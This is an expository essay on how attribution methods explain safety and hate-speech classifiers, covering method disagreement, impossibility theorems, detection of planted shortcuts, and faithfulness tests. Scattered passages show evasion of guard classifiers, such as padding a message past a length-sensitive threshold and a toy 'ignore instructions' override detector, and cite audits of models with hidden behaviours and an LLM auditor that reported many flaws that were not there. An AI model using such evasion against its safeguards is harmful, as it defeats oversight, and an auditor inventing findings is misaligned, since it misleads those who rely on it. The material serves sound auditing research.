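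The closest recent evidence on a safety classifier comes from *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which compared four explanation methods on hate-speech detectors for English and for Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Attention and gradient × input agreed most, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.45, while LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute LIME's low correlations to its scoring whole words when the other methods score pieces of words. Noise may also have contributed, because they used only 128 altered texts per LIME explanation, compared with the 5,000 that LIME's inventors used. They also trained a separate detector for each method, with that method's explanations as part of the training objective. If they compared explanations from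 different detectors, some of the disagreement would come from differences between the detectors.

Their masking results don't identify a best method either. On the Hinglish posts, removing a fixed number of the top-scoring words lowered the detector's confidence most for gradient × input (0.68, against 0.41 for Integrated Gradients). Removing every word that scored above a cut-off lowered it more for Integrated Gradients (0.82, against 0.54 for gradient × input).

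For probes on SAE features, the weights can also give a different explanation from attribution methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method on a sentiment classifier, but at most 0.04 between the probe's weights and any of the three methods. One likely reason is that a weight doesn't reflect how active a feature is. In Fomin's jailbreak example, the "non-English text" feature made the third-largest contribution despite its modest weight.

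Disagreement also matters to developers who train a model to give better reasons. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports fine-tuning language models so that their written explanations would match the attributions for their answers. Training with LIME or a version of Integrated Gradients improved the match mostly as measured by the same method used in training. A developer who reports that a guard's reasons now match its attributions therefore has to name the attribution method.

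### Two classifiers with the same attribution

A reviewer might hope to avoid these disagreements by choosing one method with good mathematical properties. Suppose two classifiers score messages only by their length, and an analyst uses Integrated Gradients, with a reference length of zero, to explain each classifier's score for a 100-character message.

| Message length | Steady classifier | Peaked classifier |
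|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 110 | 0.87 | 0.725 |

The first classifier's score rises steadily with length, while the second's reaches 0.95 at 80 characters and then falls. Integrated Gradients adds up the rises and falls between 0 and 100 characters, so it attributes $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ to length for both classifiers. SHAP with the same reference also gives 0.7. But ten more characters raise the first score and lower the second. If the threshold is 0.75, padding the message gets it past the second classifier, which the attribution doesn't show.

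No way of interpreting the number helps. Suppose a reviewer who sees 0.7 answers "a longer message would score higher" with probability $p$. The reviewer is then right about the steady classifier with probability $p$ and about the peaked one with probability $1-p$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin.

### The impossibility theorem

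Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist very generally. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties. Completeness is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, here written with attributions $\phi_j$ and reference inputs $X$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

Linearity concerns models without interactions, which need not be linear. If the score is a sum of functions, one for each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then each feature must get the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

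To state the result, take an input, one of its features, and two different ways in which the score might respond when that feature changes a little, such as rising and falling. A reviewer uses any rule at all to decide between them from the attributions. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the rule gives the right answer for the classifier with the first behaviour on which it does worst, and $q_2$ the same for the second behaviour. Then

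$$q_1 + q_2 \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around its current value, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the small neighbourhood that the reviewer is asking about. Second, the set of possible classifiers must include ones that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption. The activations that a probe reads meet the first, but a feature that can only be present or absent, such as a word, does not.

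The proof works by changing the classifier outside the neighbourhood so that the attribution takes any desired value. In the message example, if the steady classifier gave 0.5 instead of 0.1 to an empty message but stayed the same from 80 characters upwards, the attribution for the 100-character message would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, even though small changes to the message would have the same effect as before.

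Bilodeau and colleagues also study simple curves such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, because a worst-case theorem could rest on classifiers that nobody would ever train. At $x = 1$ the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. If the reference inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is $(a - 1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above 2.5. For the roughly 30% of curves with $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, the attribution is negative even though raising the feature would raise the score.

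They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each network, they changed single features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the data was text, so we don't know how well the methods would do on a prompt classifier.

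### What the theorem leaves standing

The attribution of 0.7 correctly gives the difference between the scores of this message and an empty one, and a moderator who wants to know that difference needn't worry about the theorem. But it doesn't predict what a small change to the message would do. People easily mistake it for such a prediction because "length contributed +0.7" sounds as if a longer message would score higher.

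The theorem also does not apply if the reviewer knows that the classifier is simple. If it is linear, an attribution of 0.7 over 100 characters means a slope of 0.007 per character everywhere, which rules out the peaked classifier. The same holds for the weighted sum inside a linear probe, but only with respect to the activations, because the language model that turns words into those activations is not linear.

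*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative. It starts with all the classifiers that fit the score and what a reviewer already knows, then keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels than the original set. Ruling out a few classifiers isn't enough if the rest can still fit almost any labels.

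By this definition, SHAP is informative about decision trees with a known limit on their depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values for an input depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A very deep tree can match all of those and still vary freely on other inputs. Gradients are informative if the reviewer knows that the slope is limited and can't change too quickly. Even additive models can be too complex for SHAP to be informative if their curves are unrestricted, because SHAP gives only one point on each curve. The doctors who read Caruana's pneumonia model had much more information because they could see the whole curves.

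Günther and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to add a guarantee that the explanation barely changes for nearby inputs. For the peaked classifier, the developer can't infer anything certain about 110 characters from a slope of −0.0075 at 100 characters, unless they can also guarantee that the slope stays nearly constant between 90 and 110.

The easiest option is often to skip the attribution and run the classifier again. Scoring the message at 110 characters immediately distinguishes the steady classifier from the peaked one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can answer such questions to any desired reliability, provided the score can't jump too abruptly. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether ten pixels that hold a watermark can change a model's output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90% of the time, without false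 alarms. A prompt classifier that takes 8 milliseconds per run would finish them in under three minutes.

The analyst has to define the question first. The question "Would a longer message score higher?" has no single answer for a real text classifier, because the score depends on whether the extra characters are spaces, polite phrases or further instructions.

Repeated runs also describe only the current classifier, and a developer may want a ranking that survives retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate theorem that no ranking of features that rise and fall together can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete presumably means that it orders every pair. If retraining makes a classifier switch between two nearly identical features, as it can with sparse probes, a ranking that is faithful to each classifier will keep changing, while one that always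 puts the same feature first will be wrong about many of the classifiers. The paper's solution is to combine attributions from many trained models. The two features would then come out roughly equal, which is probably the most useful thing to tell a developer.

### When agreement is evidence

Several methods can rank the same word first without providing independent evidence that it matters to the classifier. For a weighted sum, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the same reference always give identical credits, so their agreement only confirms that the software works. LIME and SHAP usually both delete or mask words, and if the classifier reacts to the broken sentences that result, both may wrongly credit the same word.

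Methods can also agree on a correct description of the classifier that readers then misinterpret. Haufe and colleagues point out that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to suppressor features, so agreement among these methods on "technical vocabulary" would not be further evidence that technical prompts are safer.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods could have failed in different ways. Suppose an analyst tests a message by deleting each word, by replacing each word with several natural alternatives, and by running Integrated Gradients with ordinary messages as the reference, and "ignore" ranks first each time. The second result can't be due to broken sentences, and the third can't be due to an odd choice of substitute, so the analyst can be fairly confident that the classifier relies on "ignore" in this message.

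Before interpreting a disagreement, the analyst should check that the methods explain the same output, use the same reference and score the same units, whether words or pieces of words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many conflicts to such choices, and argues that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which properties one prefers.

A disagreement that remains can be useful, because it can show something about the classifier that an analyst using only one of the methods would miss. For the peaked classifier, the gradient at 100 characters is negative while Integrated Gradients gives +0.7, so the score must have risen and then fallen. In the two-word classifier from earlier, the deletion credits add up to 0.5 more than the Shapley values do, which means 0.5 of the score appears only when both words are present.

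## Can an explanation reveal a flaw that nobody suspected?

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far because they already suspected them. Balkır and colleagues suspected group names, and Li and Liu suspected attackers' vocabulary. Both teams were confirming a shortcut, testing whether a classifier relies on a feature they had in mind. To discover a shortcut, an analyst must first work out which feature to test.

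Explanation methods can often confirm a suspected shortcut if it is visible, such as a word or a mark on an image. The evidence that they help people discover a shortcut nobody suspected is much weaker. The main experiments used images, and some likely flaws in a safety classifier, such as a reliance on text length, would be hard to see in highlighted words.

### A hospital tag on X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations would alert an engineer to a flaw that nobody has told her about. They imagine that she receives a finished model for grading knee arthritis from X-rays, and that the model relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images.

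To find out, the researchers deliberately built flawed models. One task was to sort hand X-rays into five age groups. They pasted the tag "MGH" onto the training images of the pre-puberty group, so the tag predicted that label even though it has nothing to do with bones. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

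A network might ignore a planted signal, so they checked each model with a "spurious score":

$$P\bigl(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{does not predict } j \text{ without it}\bigr)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. For example, a model might put 100 untagged images in age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 92 of them to the pre-puberty group, the model's score is 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all signals and classes. They therefore knew what a correct explanation would show for each model.

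### Three measures of an explanation

They then compared pairs of attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its credit. They used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images, and counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

- Known-signal detection compares the flawed model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
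- Cause for concern compares the flawed and the normal model's maps for an untagged image. A high value is bad, because an engineer who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the tag too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

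| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

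All four methods pointed to the tag when the tester applied them to a tagged image and the right class. None pointed to the blur, even though the tester knew about it.

The false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who sees a highlighted tag. Maps from normal models, which didn't use the tag, resembled the ideal map almost as much as maps from flawed models did. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model by adding and removing the tag, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the tag.

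Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the methods give no warning of an unknown tag. By their own definition, only Guided Backprop's 0.75 clearly supports this. The other three values are low, which means that the flawed and normal models produced rather different maps even for untagged images. That difference wouldn't necessarily warn the engineer, who has no normal model to compare with. The maps from two normal models might also differ just as much if the models started training from different random weights. The published tables don't include that comparison, so these values are weak evidence either way.

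### Concepts and training images

TCAV, which tests whether a model is sensitive to a concept, did better on false alarms, flagging no normal models as flawed. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester supplied examples of them, but it missed the blur. When the tester supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. The engineer would have to think of testing for hospital tags before she could use TCAV to detect the model's sensitivity to them.

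Software can also generate candidate concepts. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses those as the candidates. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this kind of segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their influence on a prediction, could even make a flawed model look sound. A common check is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image being explained, and flawed models did better on this check than normal ones. For a tagged image, the most influential training images tend to be other tagged images, which all belong to the pre-puberty group. The engineer could find the flaw by noticing the tags, but only if she chose a tagged image to explain.

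### Would people recommend the flawed model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw either explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

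| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV and had been told what to look for rejected the flawed model, with a median response of 2. Their task was easy because TCAV lists the suspected signal by name with a score next to it.

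The explanations were of some use to the others. Without a warning, every group that saw explanations gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, while the group that saw only predictions gave it a 4. The unwarned groups that saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations also rated the flawed model a point lower than the normal one. That looks like unease, but a median of 3 wouldn't stop a deployment. One-point differences may also be partly noise, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the normal one.

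### Replacing the person with a classifier

In contrast, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain plenty of information about unknown flaws, but often in a form that people can't see. They train a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a flawed or a normal model, rather than measuring how similar two maps look.

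For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations of the remaining 30 of each kind, using new images. Guessing gives 50% whatever the explanation method, so scores for different methods are comparable. The table gives the scores in percent for two image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes.

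| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential training images | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Concept extraction | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

The Integrated Gradients results on 3dshapes are surprisingly good, even for images that don't contain the signal and belong to a class that never had it in training. On these images the second classifier was right at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that would show a person which model was flawed.

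But the flaw was unknown only in a generous sense, because the second classifier had been trained on correctly labelled explanations from 70 models with exactly the same flaw. The engineer has one model and no labels. She could not train 100 models with the flaw and 100 without it unless she already knew what the flaw was. A better test of discovery would train the second classifier on models with stripes and test it on models with noise. The score also reflects any consistent difference between the two groups of models, including side effects of training on altered images.

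Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. In a simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, and perfect maps scored 1.000. On the team's own measure, the noise scored at chance level. But I'd be careful about applying this to the hand X-rays.

 Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity of almost zero for two random images, so the two teams probably computed the index differently.

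### What a hidden flaw in a text classifier looks like

All of these experiments used images, but researchers also plant signals in text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used actors' names. A name is easy to highlight, like a hospital tag, while a habit that runs through the whole text is harder to highlight, like the blur.

Length is a good example. Suppose a classifier computes

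$$z = -2 + 0.02 \times (\text{number of words}) + 0.5 \times (\text{1 if "weapon" occurs})$$

and flags a text when $z$ is above 0, which is a score above 0.5. A harmless 150-word history essay that mentions "weapon" once gets $z = 1.5$, a score of 0.82. Compared with an empty text, $z$ has risen by 3.5, and length accounts for 3.0 of that.

Deleting "weapon" lowers $z$ by 0.52, of which 0.02 comes from making the text one word shorter. Deleting any other word lowers it by only that 0.02. The display therefore shows one dark word among 149 pale ones, and a reviewer will conclude that the classifier reacted to "weapon", but the essay still scores 0.73 without that word. If the software replaces words with a mask symbol that counts as a word, the other words get no credit. The only clue to the effect of length is then the base value, which is the score for 150 mask symbols in a row and is also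 0.73.

A reviewer who suspects that the essay's length affects its score can check in a minute by shortening it. At 60 words, with "weapon" still in it, the essay scores 0.43 and the classifier no longer flags it.

Real detectors can depend on length this heavily. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) examines a score that separated spam from normal messages with an AUC of 0.919. When the researchers compared only messages of similar length, the AUC fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing. They did not find this by looking at highlighted words. SAE features can represent length, but *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies such features by comparing the longest texts with the shortest, so those researchers were also already looking for length.

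Highlights can mark formatting such as an asterisk or a heading symbol if the software treats it as a token, but a line break is easy to overlook. Fomin found that a classifier could recognise dataset origin from a probe's features, but origin may show in dozens of small habits of style, each only faintly highlighted. Highlights also can't mark something missing from the text, such as a greeting that most harmless messages contain.

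Even if explanations can show a shortcut, a reviewer will see it only by looking at a text that contains it. If a shortcut causes 1% of all flags, a reviewer who reads explanations of 50 random flags has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Marmello's discovery of "filename" in the web attack detector was more likely, because it involved a single word in a request that the classifier had got wrong.

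The reviewer also has to recognise the shortcut as a flaw. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) reports that people who see only numbers may accept an odd word as predictive without understanding why. In another user study, *NoMatterXAI* (2024), explanations helped people compare how biased several text classifiers were, but the researchers had already chosen to vary gender words.

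### Searching for candidates

Some newer methods try to generate suspicions automatically. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model comments from Civil Comments, without their toxicity labels, and asked it to propose surface patterns as short programs. From its 1,695 proposals, they removed duplicates and faulty programs and kept ten patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had another language model rewrite comments to remove each pattern, and measured how far the classifier's toxicity probability fell.

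One of the ten patterns was frequent use of "you". Removing it lowered a BERT classifier's toxicity probability by about 40 percentage points. This is an upper limit on the pattern's own effect, because the rewrites usually removed several patterns at once. In a stricter test that targeted one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

Some of the ten may not be shortcuts. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them probably does make a comment less toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava themselves argue that words like "terrible" in a film review are part of what a sentiment classifier should detect, and the same argument applies to insults in a toxicity filter.

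Programs can express some patterns that highlights can't. The same search found patterns of length and formatting in a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, although the researchers had no classifier to test in that case. It can't find patterns of topic or style that nobody can write as a short program. People can also find candidate patterns by looking at how developers make training data, which is how the researchers in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) came to suspect that guard models treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety.

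An auditor can also search for flaws without explanations, by querying the model directly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and mixed them with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

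The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it asked for the same three kinds of problems that Liu and Yang had planted. A simple script, written with the same knowledge, found all 24. These models also had only 25 inputs, while a text classifier has no fixed list of features to try. Results from *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, are somewhat similar. An automated investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model, and tools that worked well alone often didn't help the investigator.

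GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Across all 96 runs, it made 1,089 reports that a program could check, about 11 per run, and 60% of them failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

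## How should an explanation be tested before it is trusted?

An explanation of a classifier's score implies predictions about other inputs. If "kill" was the reason for a flag, replacing "kill" should usually remove the flag. Anyone who can run the classifier can check such predictions. Each check below can expose one kind of faulty explanation but can miss others.

### Run the explanation again

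LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, so an analyst can start by repeating the explanation with different random seeds. The next step is to repeat it with new reference inputs of the same kind, such as another 100 messages from the same traffic. If "kill" is among the top three words in all ten runs but "process" is in only four, the analyst should base conclusions only on "kill".

A claim about a method of training classifiers also needs to be tested over several training runs. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned a legal text encoder to predict which human-rights articles a court case concerns. They tested whether adding a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping affected accuracy. The penalty raised the F1 score by 0.014 with one random seed but lowered it with each of four others,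 and the average change over all five was −0.014.

Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right. Software that always highlighted the longest word in a prompt would give the same explanation in every run without using the classifier at all.

### Scramble the classifier's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. They replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on until every layer is random. At each stage they compare the new explanation with the original.

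Randomizing image networks changed the plain gradient's maps, as it should. The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative signals, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without any classifier. This casts doubt on Guided Backprop's result in the later hospital-tag experiment, where it matched the ideal map best. A pasted tag has sharp edges, which such a method would mark whether or not the classifier used them.

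After the researchers randomised many layers, the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps still showed the outline of a bird. But the rank correlation between the signed values in these maps and those in the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same fall for Integrated Gradients on an image network.

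The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. A probe on SAE features has the same problem. Fomin's probe on Llama had about 47 active features per token, and an inactive feature contributes nothing, so a probe with random weights would list the same features. An analyst who compared only the overlap between the two lists would wrongly conclude that the explanation ignores the weights. Comparing the signs and order of the active features avoids this mistake.

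Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues also shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its explanations with those of the network trained on the original labels. If an explanation stays the same, it can't reflect any link between inputs and labels.

Passing either test shows that the explanation depends on what the classifier learned, but not that the explanation is correct. A method that reversed every sign, so that "kill" appeared to lower the danger score, would pass whenever the correct method did.

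### Mask the highlighted words, and some others

Masking the highlighted words tests whether they affect the classifier's verdict. For example, an analyst might take 200 flagged prompts, mask the three words with the highest attributions in each, and find that 60% lose their flag.

That figure alone is not evidence for the explanation. Some of the prompts may have scored just above the threshold, where any change could remove the flag. Masking three words can also turn a short prompt into nonsense, and the classifier may pass it for that reason. If masking three random words also removed 58% of the flags, the highlights would be almost worthless.

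So the analyst takes another 200 flagged prompts, masks three random words in each, and finds that 25% lose their flag. The difference is 35 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} = 0.35 \pm 0.09$$

or 26 to 44 points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

The analyst can also mask the two sets of words in separate copies of the same 200 prompts. Suppose 80 prompts lose their flag only in the copy without the highlighted words, 10 only in the copy without the random words, and 40 in both copies. The difference is again 35 points, but the interval narrows slightly to 27 to 43.

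The random words have to resemble the highlighted ones. Many words in a prompt are short grammatical ones such as "to" and "the", while attribution methods usually highlight nouns and verbs. Masking any three nouns or verbs might remove far more than 25% of the flags. A fairer control would draw words of the same type and similar length from similar positions in the prompt.

The masking test also favours methods such as LIME and SHAP. They often choose words because masking them lowers the score, so masking the same words again partly repeats the original calculation. Replacing the words with others instead of masking them makes the test more independent.

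Even a fair test measures only the combined effect of the three highlighted words. One of them may account for all of it, and three other words might have a larger effect.

### Why masks create unnatural sentences, and what infilling changes

A classifier learns from complete sentences, so its score for a sentence with missing words may reflect the gaps themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this when running LIME on the text encoder BERT, using texts whose most important words were known. LIME usually found more of those words when it replaced words with the unknown-word symbol than with the mask symbol. In one experiment on short film reviews, it found 88% with the first and 62% with the second. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT sees the unknown-word symbol, but not the mask symbol, while learning the classification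 task. Deleting words worked worse, on average, than using either symbol.

Infilling, which Balkır and colleagues used for their necessity scores, replaces each mask with words that a language model predicts are likely in that position. "How to kill a computer process?" might become "How to start a computer process?". The classifier then scores a normal sentence, so if the flag disappears, damage to the sentence is less likely to be the reason.

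But infilled words, like any substitute, change the comparison and can hide a word's effect. Suppose the prompt is "How to kill my neighbour and hide the body". A language model given everything except "kill" may well fill the gap with "murder". The classifier would still flag the prompt, so "kill" would look unimportant even though the classifier relies on it.

An analyst can reduce this problem by excluding the original word and its close synonyms, drawing several replacements for each gap, and reading a sample of the results. The random control words also need infilling, or the comparison will mix the effect of the words with the effect of the method.

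### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers often measure the same effects with probabilities instead of counting lost flags. DeYoung and colleagues defined the two most common measures in a benchmark called ERASER. If $p(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in its verdict on the full text $x$, and $R$ is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

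A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence a lot. It also has low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone keep the confidence high. (The name is unfortunate, since a value of 0 means that the words are completely sufficient.)

Two invented classifiers from earlier show how the measures can differ. The "bomb" classifier gives 0.9 to any text with "bomb" or "explosive". The "override" classifier gives 0.9 to text with both "ignore" and "instructions", but only 0.3 for "ignore" alone and 0.2 for "instructions" alone. In each case, the text contains both words and the explanation highlights one of them.

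| Classifier | Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | "bomb" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Override | "ignore" | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

"Bomb" has perfect sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. "Ignore" has high comprehensiveness, but the word alone doesn't come close to reproducing the score.

Highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness too, so a comparison is fair only between explanations of the same length. El Kacemi and colleagues fixed the length at 1%, 5% and 10% of the tokens and measured the absolute change in probability. For their ordinary classifier, the average sufficiency of the SHAP explanations was 0.129 at 1% and 0.128 at 10%, so keeping ten times as many words made almost no difference. For the classifier with the penalty, it rose from 0.160 to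 0.180, so keeping more of the highlighted words moved the prediction further from the original.

El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful. The change was in the same direction for all five seeds and also appeared with Integrated Gradients. But a legal document with at least 90% of its text replaced by mask symbols is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The odd rise with length suggests that the measure partly captures how the classifier reacts to masks. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen words would have given a baseline for that reaction.

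### Removing features and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test by Hooker and colleagues that avoids giving a classifier unfamiliar inputs. The analyst explains every training and test example, removes the top-ranked features, and trains a new classifier on what is left. If accuracy falls more than it does when the same number of random features are removed, the explanations picked out useful information. Bastings and colleagues cite a version for text by Madsen and colleagues, who found that the performance of explanation methods depended on the task.

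A correct explanation can fail this test because the retrained classifier can use other features. Suppose every dangerous training prompt contains both "bomb" and "explosive", and the original classifier relies only on "bomb". A correct explanation ranks "bomb" first. But after the analyst removes that word from every prompt, the retrained classifier learns to use "explosive" and is as accurate as before. Fomin suspected this kind of compensation when removing 14 shortcut features barely changed a probe's accuracy.

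The masks can also reveal the label. If an explanation method tends to highlight the last word in dangerous prompts and the first word in harmless ones, the new classifier can learn to predict the label from the mask's position. Its accuracy may then stay high even though the method removed the right words.

A large drop in accuracy after retraining shows that the removed features carried information that the remaining ones did not replace. This helps in deciding which data to collect or which sensor to keep. It is weaker evidence about how the original classifier made its decisions. The analyst also has to train new classifiers for every explanation method, ideally with several random seeds each.

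### Planting a word shortcut

Most tests have no answer key, because nobody knows which words a real classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues create one by teaching a classifier a shortcut themselves. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Insert it into copies of real examples, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates.
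3. Train one classifier on the original data and another on the original data plus these copies.
4. Check that the second classifier uses the shortcut.
5. Explain its decisions with each method.
6. Count how often the planted words come out on top.

The check in step 4 uses a test set in which only the shortcut predicts the label. The BERT classifiers with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on these sets, while those without it were right half the time, no better than guessing. So the planted words must have driven the predictions of the classifiers with the shortcut.

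Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that counts only if a second word is also present, and two words whose order determines the label. The table gives the percentage of planted words that each method ranked at the top for BERT and the older LSTM, both trained to detect toxicity in Wikipedia comments.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word with companion | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word with companion | LSTM: ordered pair |
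|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99 | 99 | 100 | 37 | 54 | 56 |
| Gradient × input | 41 | 43 | 47 | 100 | 68 | 88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 41 | 43 | 47 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 100 | 59 | 78 | 100 | 85 | 66 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a developer can't rely on results from a different kind of classifier. The details of how a method was set up also mattered. A word's gradient is a vector with one number for each dimension of the word's own vector. Scoring each word by the length of its gradient vector found nearly all the planted words in BERT, but scoring it by the average of the gradient's numbers found fewer than half. LIME found all the single planted words in BERT when it used 3,000 altered texts, but only 67% when it used 100.

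Success with single words doesn't guarantee success with combinations, as LIME's results for BERT show. Finding only one word of a pair may not help a reviewer much. For the LSTM, the gradient's length found about half of the words in the companion shortcut, but a reviewer would have had to read an average of 26 words down the ranking to find both.

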